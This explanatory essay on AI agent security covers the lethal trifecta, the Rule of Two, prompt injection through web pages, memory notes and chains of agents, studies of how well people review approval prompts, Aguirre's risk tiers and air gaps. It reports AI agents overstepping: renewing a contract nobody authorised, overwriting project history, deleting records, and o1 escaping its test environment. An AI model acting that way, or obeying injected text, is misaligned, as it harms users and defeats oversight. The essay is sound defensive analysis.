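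| Sensitive access and power to act | Maintains a customer database on staff instructions | It misunderstands a request and deletes live records |
| All three | Reads and answers its owner's email | An attacker steals or alters whatever it can reach |

The salary example can happen without an attacker or a malfunction. Databricks' *Agentic AI Security* warns that without proper controls, anyone who uses an agent effectively gets the agent's permissions instead of their own.

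The deleted database could easily be a greater loss than a stolen inbox. Keeping strangers' text away from the database agent protects against prompt injection but not against the agent's own mistakes. So the seven permitted combinations are not equally safe, and some allow an agent to do serious damage.

### The pair marked "safe"

The original diagram hid this. It showed three overlapping circles and, according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labelled every overlap between two circles "Safe" and the centre "Danger".

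Willison liked the rule a lot, but objected to one of those overlaps. An agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. He also saw that an exception for this pair would undermine the rule's simplicity. People would have to remember "any two, except these two", and they might soon need another exception for cases like the database agent.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. He explained that an agent without B can write and communicate freely, "but not with any systems that matter" to its user's security. It might work in a tightly sealed sandbox, for example. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" on the diagram's overlaps, Willison reports, but it did not add an exception.

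Ayzenberg's reply answers most of the objection. An agent that can alter something important has both sensitive access and the power to act, so if it also reads strangers' text, it has all three properties and needs supervision. The rule then roughly means that an unsupervised agent that reads strangers' text should not be able to leak anything private or change anything important.

That is a sensible rule, but it now depends heavily on how people interpret the word "sensitive". Willison had been writing about prompt injection for three years and still seems to have read B more narrowly than Ayzenberg meant it. A developer who makes the same mistake could approve a dangerous agent. Ayzenberg's definition also covers only harm to the agent's user, so it doesn't protect the strangers who receive the abuse.

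### Partial limits

It is harder to tell whether an agent "can change state" than whether a program is written in C++, because changing state covers everything from saving a draft to wiring a million dollars. The other two properties also come in degrees. A colleague's email is less suspect than a stranger's, and a list of office phone numbers is less sensitive than the payroll.

Limiting a property without removing it can make attacks much less likely to succeed. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* reports a test on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks, such as paying a bill, in which the data the agent reads contains a hostile instruction. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent could use every banking or chat function available, and 7% of the time when it could use only the functions its task required.

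Someone counting properties would miss much of this improvement. An agent that reads strangers' text, sees the bank balance and can send money has all three properties, no matter how many other functions its developer removes. But they would still notice the remaining risk. Every attack that still worked used only functions the task needed, and about half of them used the function meant for paying the bill to send money to the attacker.

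The 7% is probably a best case. The researchers took each list of permitted functions from a reference solution to the task, while a real developer has to choose before knowing exactly what the user will ask. They also tested only one model, GPT-4o mini.

### Instructions that outlive a session

A limit on each session protects the user only if nothing harmful passes from one session to the next. Many agents now keep notes between sessions to remember their users' preferences.

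Suppose an assistant spends Monday researching suppliers on the web, with no access to company systems. Hostile text on a page causes it to record in its notes that the user has approved a supplier's new bank account. On Tuesday, in a new session, the assistant opens the company's accounts, reads only trusted files and consults its notes. Neither session appears to have more than two of the three properties, but Monday's hostile text can now affect Tuesday's payments.

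*Hidden in Memory* (2026) shows that the first half of this is realistic. The researchers wrote texts that could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false memories about a user. Those memories could influence the assistants' behaviour, including their use of tools, after the original text was gone. Protective instructions in the prompt helped inconsistently.

A planted note matters only if the agent acts on it, so *MemHarmBench* (2026) measures separately whether an agent keeps a planted rule and whether it follows the rule in a later session. *Bad Memory* (2026) adds an unrelated task in between, during which the agent may rewrite its notes, and checks whether the planted text remains at the end.

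Companies are already trying a mild form of this attack. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes links that open an AI assistant with a request already typed in, telling it to remember a company as a source to recommend. Microsoft found many attempts, with varying success.

mbgsec asked whether changing state includes changing the agent's own memory. Counting it that way wouldn't help here, because Monday's session was already allowed to change things. It would be better to count the note as untrusted input on Tuesday. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* supports this approach: if an attacker can control any of a model's input, developers must assume that he can control all of its output. The cost is high, however. An assistant that took notes while reading strangers' text would have property A in every later session, unless someone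 checked or erased the notes.

Ordinary shared files can cause the same problem. Willison describes an incident at Cline, which makes a coding assistant. An AI agent there sorted bug reports from the public, and a hostile report could make it tamper with a store of reusable files. A separate nightly process, which held the credentials for publishing Cline's software, loaded those files. An attacker published an unauthorised version, though all it did was install another AI agent. Someone who inspected only the bug-sorting agent would not have found the publishing credentials.

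### Teams of agents

The invoice-handling team described earlier, in which a planted note got a supplier's bank details changed, had five agents. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* reports that all five obeyed the Rule of Two. One read suppliers' email and could do nothing else. The other four could see private data and change something, but couldn't open the mailbox.

But the email agent passed text to the agent that checked invoices, which passed it to the coordinator, and the agents that approved and made payments could read notes in a shared ledger. A stranger's text could therefore reach all four agents with the power to act, so the team as a whole broke the rule. The planted note reached the coordinator in 23 of the 40 runs, far more often than the coordinator followed it. No money went missing during the test, because the team had already approved the invoices for payment to the old accounts.

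Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves the general point that two agents can together produce a forbidden result that neither could produce alone, if each holds one of the two ingredients it needs. Spera accepts that security engineers have known this for decades. For AI agents, this result means that checking each one separately can never guarantee that the team is safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds that, in practice, the agents may belong to different owners with different safety checks, so nobody may be able to inspect the whole team.

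Someone who does control the whole team can apply the rule to the team as a whole. The invoice team then has all three properties and needs supervision, as would most teams that do useful office work. Dividing a job among several agents therefore gives little protection by itself. The invoice team complied with the rule only after an ordinary program replaced the agent that read the mail.

### The limits Meta acknowledges

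Meta concedes many of these points. It warns in its post that following the rule is not enough to protect against agents' mistakes, excessive privileges or spam, or against lesser results of prompt injection such as misinformation in an answer. It tells developers to use the rule alongside older principles, such as giving each program only the access it needs. So the deleted database and the abusive messages don't contradict Meta's claims, because Meta left those harms to other safeguards.

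Memory and teams, by contrast, can let through the attacks that the rule is meant to stop, and Meta's list of limitations mentions neither. Meta also says that following the framework reduces the severity of risks "deterministically". That is reasonable where software blocks an action every time, but too strong for human approval, and Meta itself gives the example of a user who confirms a warning without thinking. Meta adds that some background tasks will be hard to fit into the rule because asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

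### Industry guidance in 2026

Databricks, which sells data and AI software, built a guide to securing agents around the Rule of Two, with nine controls on data access, inputs and outbound traffic. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a similar approach for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. The approach blocks outbound traffic by default and requires human approval before a session can combine all three properties. Kubernetes suits this well because administrators can control each property with existing settings.

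The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, is more cautious in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), which calls the rule "one proposed mitigation" that may suit higher-risk uses and notes that it can make agents less useful. The document cites Meta but describes the three properties in Willison's original terms, with external communication alone as the third. This leaves out the ability to change things, whose addition was the main improvement Willison had welcomed. Under the Forum's wording, an agent could read strangers' invoices, see the company's accounts and change a supplier's bank details, as long as it couldn't send anything out.

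Google protects Chrome's browsing agent differently. It restricts which sites the agent can interact with, and a second AI model blocks actions that don't serve the user's goal. Google shows this second model only a description of each proposed action, so a hostile web page can't influence it directly.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) doesn't mention the Rule of Two. It tells security teams to review capabilities both alone and in combination, and to review them again whenever a tool changes. Instead of counting properties, teams should work out an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing it can do before someone or something else has to make a decision. This takes longer and requires knowing the business well.

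OpenAI's approach can, however, catch problems that don't involve attackers. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it so that it can keep working. The supplier and the amount are within the agent's limits, but nobody has authorised it to commit the company to a new contract. The agent would satisfy the Rule of Two if it read only trusted documents, but OpenAI's approach would require a separate approval before the renewal.

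## Asking a person to approve what an AI agent does

OpenAI would send the unwanted renewal to a person for approval, and Meta lets an agent have all three risky properties if a person supervises it. Both rely on the much older rule of keeping a human in the loop. For AI agents, this usually means *human approval*, which requires a person to confirm an action before it runs. For example, a coding agent shows its user a command in a permission prompt and runs it only if the user approves.

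Governments rely on the rule too. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that it is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on public-sector AI. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act applies it to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires companies to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively, and can understand the system's limits, overrule its output and stop it safely. At least two competent people must each confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. These duties begin in December 2027 for some high-risk systems and in August 2028 for others, according to an annotated copy of *Article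 14*.

The rule is safe to follow only if the person reads the request, understands what the action will do and is willing to refuse. A company can't easily tell when these conditions aren't met, because careful and careless approvals look the same in the log. Similarly, surgical teams can tick off a checklist without making the checks.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Before Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it tested whether people reject dangerous commands when asked to approve them. Auto mode replaces the user's approval with an automated check. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether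 the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check stopped 937 (89%). Testers stopped the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

Having a person review whatever the check let through would have added very little in this study. The check alone stopped 937 commands (89.0%) and missed 116. The testers stopped only six of those 116, so the two together would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

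These numbers should be treated with caution. Anthropic was comparing its own product with the alternative, and it wanted to make auto mode the default, partly because Claude can work longer when nobody has to approve each step. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. A developer has a strong reason to stop a command that would delete her database, and she knows her project well enough to notice when a command doesn't belong there. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

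The automated check may also look better here than it would in ordinary use, because the commands were clearly dangerous. In an earlier test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the study of testers, and a reviewer that refused everything would score 100%. But the check blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in the earlier test, so excessive caution probably doesn't explain its score in the study.

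None of this seems likely to close the gap. If developers working on their own projects caught three times as large a share of the dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them. Willison accepted that the automated check is better than constant human approval, but pointed out that it still let 11% through.

Anthropic's other comparison is weaker. Anthropic had an AI model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

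These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often each mode causes harm. Suppose ten in every 10,000 sessions are seriously harmful in each mode, and the safety systems flag all ten. If they also flag 150 harmless manual sessions and 390 harmless automatic ones, the harm rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.5%, even though the two modes are equally safe. Users also choose which mode to use, and some may keep manual approval for riskier projects.

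### What users do with permission prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are routine, and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, which shows that they are willing to say no, though they may often do so because they want the work done differently rather than because the plan is dangerous.

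Many users avoid approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for careless approvals, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

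In *Let the Agent Do It?*, by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 47.7% of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing requests defeats the point of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These figures are self-reported, so the true level of care is probably lower.

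### Why people miss the dangerous request

People respond less to a signal the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they viewed repeated security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply after only the second exposure and kept falling. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, followed users for three weeks and found that they heeded permission warnings much less over time. Varying the look of the warnings slowed the decline considerably.

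Habituation is consistent with the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study, but it doesn't explain as well why testers did so badly at the start. They may already have been in the habit of ignoring warnings. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) suggests that people who learn to ignore warnings in one setting may do the same in similar ones, and people who work with software have clicked through many dialog boxes. The review also reports that attention recovers after a break from the warnings.

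People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare. When they search pictures for a target that appears in 10% of them or fewer, they can miss it 40% of the time or more, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The effect has worried researchers who study radiologists and airport baggage screeners, whose targets are rarer still. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the misses to drifting attention. When a tester's dangerous command came after 50 ordinary ones, it made up less than 2% of the prompts so far.

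People do better in experiments where bad requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. Rarity alone can't explain the difference in results, because the experiments differ in too many other ways. Yan's bad actions were also much milder, and some participants may have liked them. For example, 30 of 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

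The rare-target effect is hard to fix. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the picture they haven't looked at. The evidence is mixed on whether using two searchers helps. This casts some doubt on Article 14's requirement that two people check biometric matches, though checking a match is a different task from searching for a rare object.

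A further problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system recommends. Researchers distinguish errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, from errors of commission, where they follow bad advice despite evidence against it. Approving a dangerous command is close to an error of commission, since the agent proposed it. The agent's previous 50 proposals were probably fine, which makes this one easier to trust.

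Article 14 deals with this by requiring companies to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for reducing the bias between AI suppliers and the organisations that use their systems. Awareness may not help much, though. The psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that experts are susceptible too and that training and instructions don't prevent the bias.

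Wu and colleagues also found that 70% of developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association persisted after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The finding suggests that briefing people about the dangers won't be enough to make them careful, though it doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes them careless.

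### What a prompt leaves out

Even an attentive reviewer may not have the information to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files, and identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the script.

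Sometimes the danger lies in what the agent did before it asked for approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A note planted in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse unless she knows where the file's contents came from.

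The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided the volunteers equally among four versions of the prompt:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
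| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped. It is less certain that adding a statement of the overall effect improves on a plain log, because with 20 people per version the difference could be due to chance. Even with the best version, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long as with the short description. Someone who handles 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27. Real users would probably do worse than these volunteers, because fewer than half of the requests they see will be unsafe.

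The better prompts also depend on software that can trace where a file came from. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor detected 89.2% of violations. When it misses one, the reviewer sees a reassuring summary of an unsafe action.

### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

Requiring people to check an algorithm's decisions can do harm if they are poor at catching errors, according to Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. He argues that people can't do what these policies require, so the policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems without fixing them. Officials feel safe adopting an algorithm because a person will check it. When it causes harm, the blame falls on that person instead of on the vendor or the agency that chose the system.

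One of Green's examples is the *Loomis* case, in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion and on written warnings about the score's limits to prevent its misuse. Green argues that this assumes, without proof, that judges can tell when a score is wrong.

The harm from the false sense of security depends on what would have happened without the human check. If an agency would have bought the algorithm anyway, a weak reviewer is better than none. Even Anthropic's testers stopped 143 dangerous commands. But if a company decides not to isolate its coding agent because a developer approves every command, it has replaced a strong protection with a weak one and would have been safer if nobody had trusted the approvals.

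Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit its case for public review. Anthropic's experiment provides roughly this kind of evidence, although it came from the vendor and long after developers had begun relying on permission prompts.

### Keeping approval for a few large decisions

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. One good reason to ask users is that they know what they meant, while an automated check can misjudge it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined from the earlier test of auto mode, the check correctly identified an action as destructive but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In one case, the user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and Claude took that as permission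 to overwrite the project's history.

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

Asking less often could also increase the share of prompts that involve dangerous actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, two of them dangerous, and an automated check refers suspicious ones to a person. If the check catches 89% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones, as in Anthropic's tests, the person will see about six prompts instead of 1,000, and nearly a third of them will be for dangerous actions.

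Yan's experiment suggests that asking for approval gives limited protection. In one version, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved 46% of those seven, slightly more than the 40% approved by people who reviewed all 18 actions. In another version, participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Higher stakes don't guarantee more care either. Wu and colleagues found that, for most types of action, developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

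A company that keeps human approval for its largest decisions still needs to find out whether the approvers are paying attention. Airports check their screeners by projecting fake weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage and telling them afterwards which ones were fake. Becker and colleagues tested the idea on students searching for a letter T among Ls. Mixing in extra pictures that always contained a T helped the students find the rare Ts in the other pictures, with no increase in false alarms. But the benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. Fake deletion commands might therefore help developers notice real deletions but do little to help them spot a data leak.

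## Autonomy, generality and intelligence: a three-part test for advanced AI

The lethal trifecta, the Rule of Two and human approval all limit what people let an existing model do. Physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a rule about which systems anyone should build in the first place. He thinks the worst dangers come from AI that is strong in three properties at once:

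- **autonomy**, or "independence of action"
- **generality**, or "scope and task breadth"
- **intelligence**, or "competence at cognitive tasks"

When Aguirre wrote, only humans combined high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that a machine that did so could replace people wholesale, and that no one could control its successors. He wants developers not to build such a machine until someone can guarantee that it is safe. In the meantime, they would build "Tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it lacks this combination and people can control it.

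Under Aguirre's proposal, a developer's duties grow with the number of properties in which a system is strong. Many of these duties involve a *safety case*, a documented, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to use.

| Tier | Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | One | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
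| RT-2 | Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing limited risk, and features such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Any model above set computing limits | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The tiers allow a developer with permission to build a system that has all three properties, and the only outright ban is based on computing power. The tiers are stricter than Meta's rule, which allows any two of its three properties, because a system with two already needs registration and audits.

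Aguirre would also change liability law, since this could take effect sooner than regulation. The developer of a system strong in all three would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if the developer was not at fault. A developer who could show that a system was weak, narrow or passive would face the ordinary rules, under which liability usually requires proof of fault.

### Three systems put to the test

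AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Aguirre counts it as strong in intelligence because it performs at expert level on its task, but it can't do anything else and takes no actions, which puts it in RT-1.

A chatbot without tools is harder to classify. Aguirre's own example is GPT-4, which he rates as strong only in generality, so it falls in RT-1 with AlphaFold. A chatbot built on a late-2026 model is strong in both generality and intelligence. It would also count as autonomous, even if it only answers questions, because Aguirre includes systems that "can easily be made to perform" long tasks without much supervision. The models behind today's chatbots also run coding agents, so this one would go in RT-3 even with its tools switched off. Very few of the best current models would qualify for the lighter treatment Aguirre offers to general, capable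 but passive systems.

For the coding agent itself, the best evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures an agent's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. It published its latest results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

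METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty and that agents usually finish several times faster than people do, so a week-long horizon doesn't mean that an agent works alone for a week. Even so, an agent that completes a task that takes a person a week has planned and carried out many steps without help, which is what Aguirre means by strong autonomy. The underlying model is general too, although METR's tasks are mostly about software and provide little evidence of its generality.

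Its intelligence is more debatable, because Aguirre requires a general model to match experts across a broad range of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at this kind of work. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model was clearly below it a year earlier. A developer could cite these weaknesses to argue for RT-2, but RT-3 seems more natural for a system that is already expert at so much else.

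### What the triad captures

People have argued for years about when AI will reach "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, without agreeing on what it is. Leaked documents reportedly showed that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined it as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. The usual definition, "human-level" AI, isn't much better, because people differ enormously in ability and an AI system can be far better than them at arithmetic but worse at something else.

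Two people who disagree about whether the coding agent is AGI can use Aguirre's three properties to find where they differ. They may well agree that it is general and autonomous. They can then argue about how good its judgement is, which METR's tests can help to settle.

The triad also allows for powerful tools. A rule against very capable AI would cover AlphaFold, although it took only about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4. Aguirre would happily give biologists more tools like it. He compares such tools to a chainsaw, which is dangerous in a different way from a pet tiger.

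### Where "strong" begins

All three properties come in degrees, and measurements of them depend heavily on the tasks used. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. A company wanting to stay out of RT-3 could cite the nine minutes, while a regulator could cite the work week from METR's tests. Part of that difference comes from the success rate each figure assumes, but lawmakers would have to choose one.

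Hours are also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Progress from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a regulator had set a threshold at five minutes and later raised it to 25, AI systems would have reached the new threshold very soon after the old one.

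Aguirre accepts that his categories are points on a continuous scale. He would have companies, government agencies and campaign groups work out the definitions together, and developers would have to show that their systems qualify for lighter rules. The computing limit is his backstop, because a regulator can count arithmetic operations without first defining intelligence. He suggests limits of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ per second for running it.

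This backstop weakens as methods improve. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition which found that the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable models, the computing they need would fall almost a hundredfold in five years. A model that now takes 10²⁷ operations to train would then take about 10²⁵, or half of what GPT-4 used. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit in response, but he concedes that a limit on computing might not stay useful for long.

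### Adding autonomy later

The premise of the rule is that a system without one of the properties will stay that way. This is often false for autonomy. A user can turn a capable chatbot into an agent with little more than a short program that runs the commands the model writes and sends back the results.

Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system "that can't be easily turned autonomous". He says developers could train models to be bad at planning or build "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Either approach would make a model less useful, since people often want a plan.

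Some people who share Aguirre's fears doubt that developers have this much control. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix some broken tests. A single incident doesn't establish a general tendency, but Aguirre also thinks that greatly increasing any one of the three properties tends to increase the others.

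### Harm from narrow systems

An AI system expert in virology might help someone make a dangerous virus, even if it knew nothing else and took no actions. If it were classified by how many of the three properties it has, it would be in RT-1 with AlphaFold, so a developer could train it without telling anyone.

Aguirre says in another footnote that such a system should probably go in a higher tier. This is sensible, but Willison worried about this kind of exception with the Rule of Two. Someone who remembers only the three properties won't know that virology is an exception.

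Tools can also help people do harm deliberately. Aguirre gives the example of someone who wants a chemical weapon and can't find chemists willing to make one. He thinks improving current safeguards may be enough to stop AI from doing the chemists' work, if companies control access to their models. He wants strict limits on which models developers may release for anyone to download and modify.

### Why companies combine all three

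Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push developers towards autonomy, partly because human involvement limits speed. If a person takes up half the time needed for a trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the overall speed. More generally, if the person's share of the time is *h*, improving the AI can speed up the work by at most a factor of 1/*h*. So as the AI improves, a company gains more by removing the person.

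The person may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players mainly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen also argues that autonomy makes AI more intelligent. An agent can learn more efficiently by choosing which data to study, which experiment to run next and when to stop, much as a medical trial that may end early often needs fewer patients. An agent can also decline to act, so in principle it can do anything a tool can do and sometimes more, provided it has learned when acting doesn't help.

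Some recent evidence suggests that AI helps to build better AI. METR, which had extensive access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own research work probably explained most of the acceleration (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't check these findings properly. If the estimate is roughly right, a company that kept its models as passive tools could fall behind quickly.

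Branwen's argument gives a reason to expect that companies won't follow Aguirre's rule voluntarily, but it is compatible with Aguirre's claim about danger. Aguirre also expects companies not to comply voluntarily, which is why he wants strict liability to make the combination expensive. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of disaster could slow the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them would remain.

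Aguirre and Branwen disagree more about what the world would give up by building only tools. Aguirre thinks people could get almost everything they want from tools, though cures for diseases would take longer. If Branwen is right that tools will also be less intelligent, the world would give up more than Aguirre suggests, and governments would find it harder to maintain the limit.

### Switching a property off

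Someone who runs an email agent can remove part of the lethal trifecta by changing the agent's settings. The three properties in Aguirre's test belong partly to the model itself, so they are harder to remove.

Autonomy is the easiest of the three to limit in a particular product. A company can withhold tools, cap the number of steps or require approval, and enforce these limits on its own servers. It has less control when a customer connects the model to other software, because the model can still plan.

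Developers mostly decide how general a model will be before they train it. AlphaFold is narrow because DeepMind built it for proteins. A developer can train a general model to refuse certain subjects, but the knowledge usually remains in the model. Aguirre expects that developers with limited computing power might use half of it for general training and half for a narrower range of tasks. The resulting model would be superhuman at a few things and close to human level at the rest.

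A developer can limit a model's intelligence by training a smaller one, and a regulator can do so by capping the computing that goes into it. Aguirre also describes chips that would need new permission to keep running after a set amount of computation, so a regulator could stop a model by refusing permission. He says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of this system, but governments would still have to require its use and agree on who gives permission.

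Apart from the controls on chips, few of these limits still work once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. Users can add tools to their own copies and train away the refusals. Aguirre therefore wants regulators assessing a widely available model to assume that people will remove every safeguard they can.

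## Air gaps in industrial and military networks

An *air gap* is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and outside networks. Engineers in power stations, factories and the armed forces have relied on air gaps for decades. Taking a computer off a network is much easier than taking autonomy out of an AI model that already has it.

Data can still cross an air gap. Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007) defines an air gap as a separation between two systems that have no physical connection, where data moves between them by hand, under human control. Its example is two computers on opposite sides of a room, with a person carrying a disk from one to the other. Spinellis, in *A Better Air Gap*, calls this "a manually operated firewall", because the person should inspect whatever crosses.

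Shirey's definition doesn't mention wireless links. In 2022, a group that sets rules for companies issuing website security certificates discussed adding the words "or wirelessly". Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, expected the term to mean that nobody could cross the gap without physically handling something.

People also use the term loosely for weaker arrangements:

| Arrangement | How data crosses | What a remote attacker can still do |
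|---|---|---|
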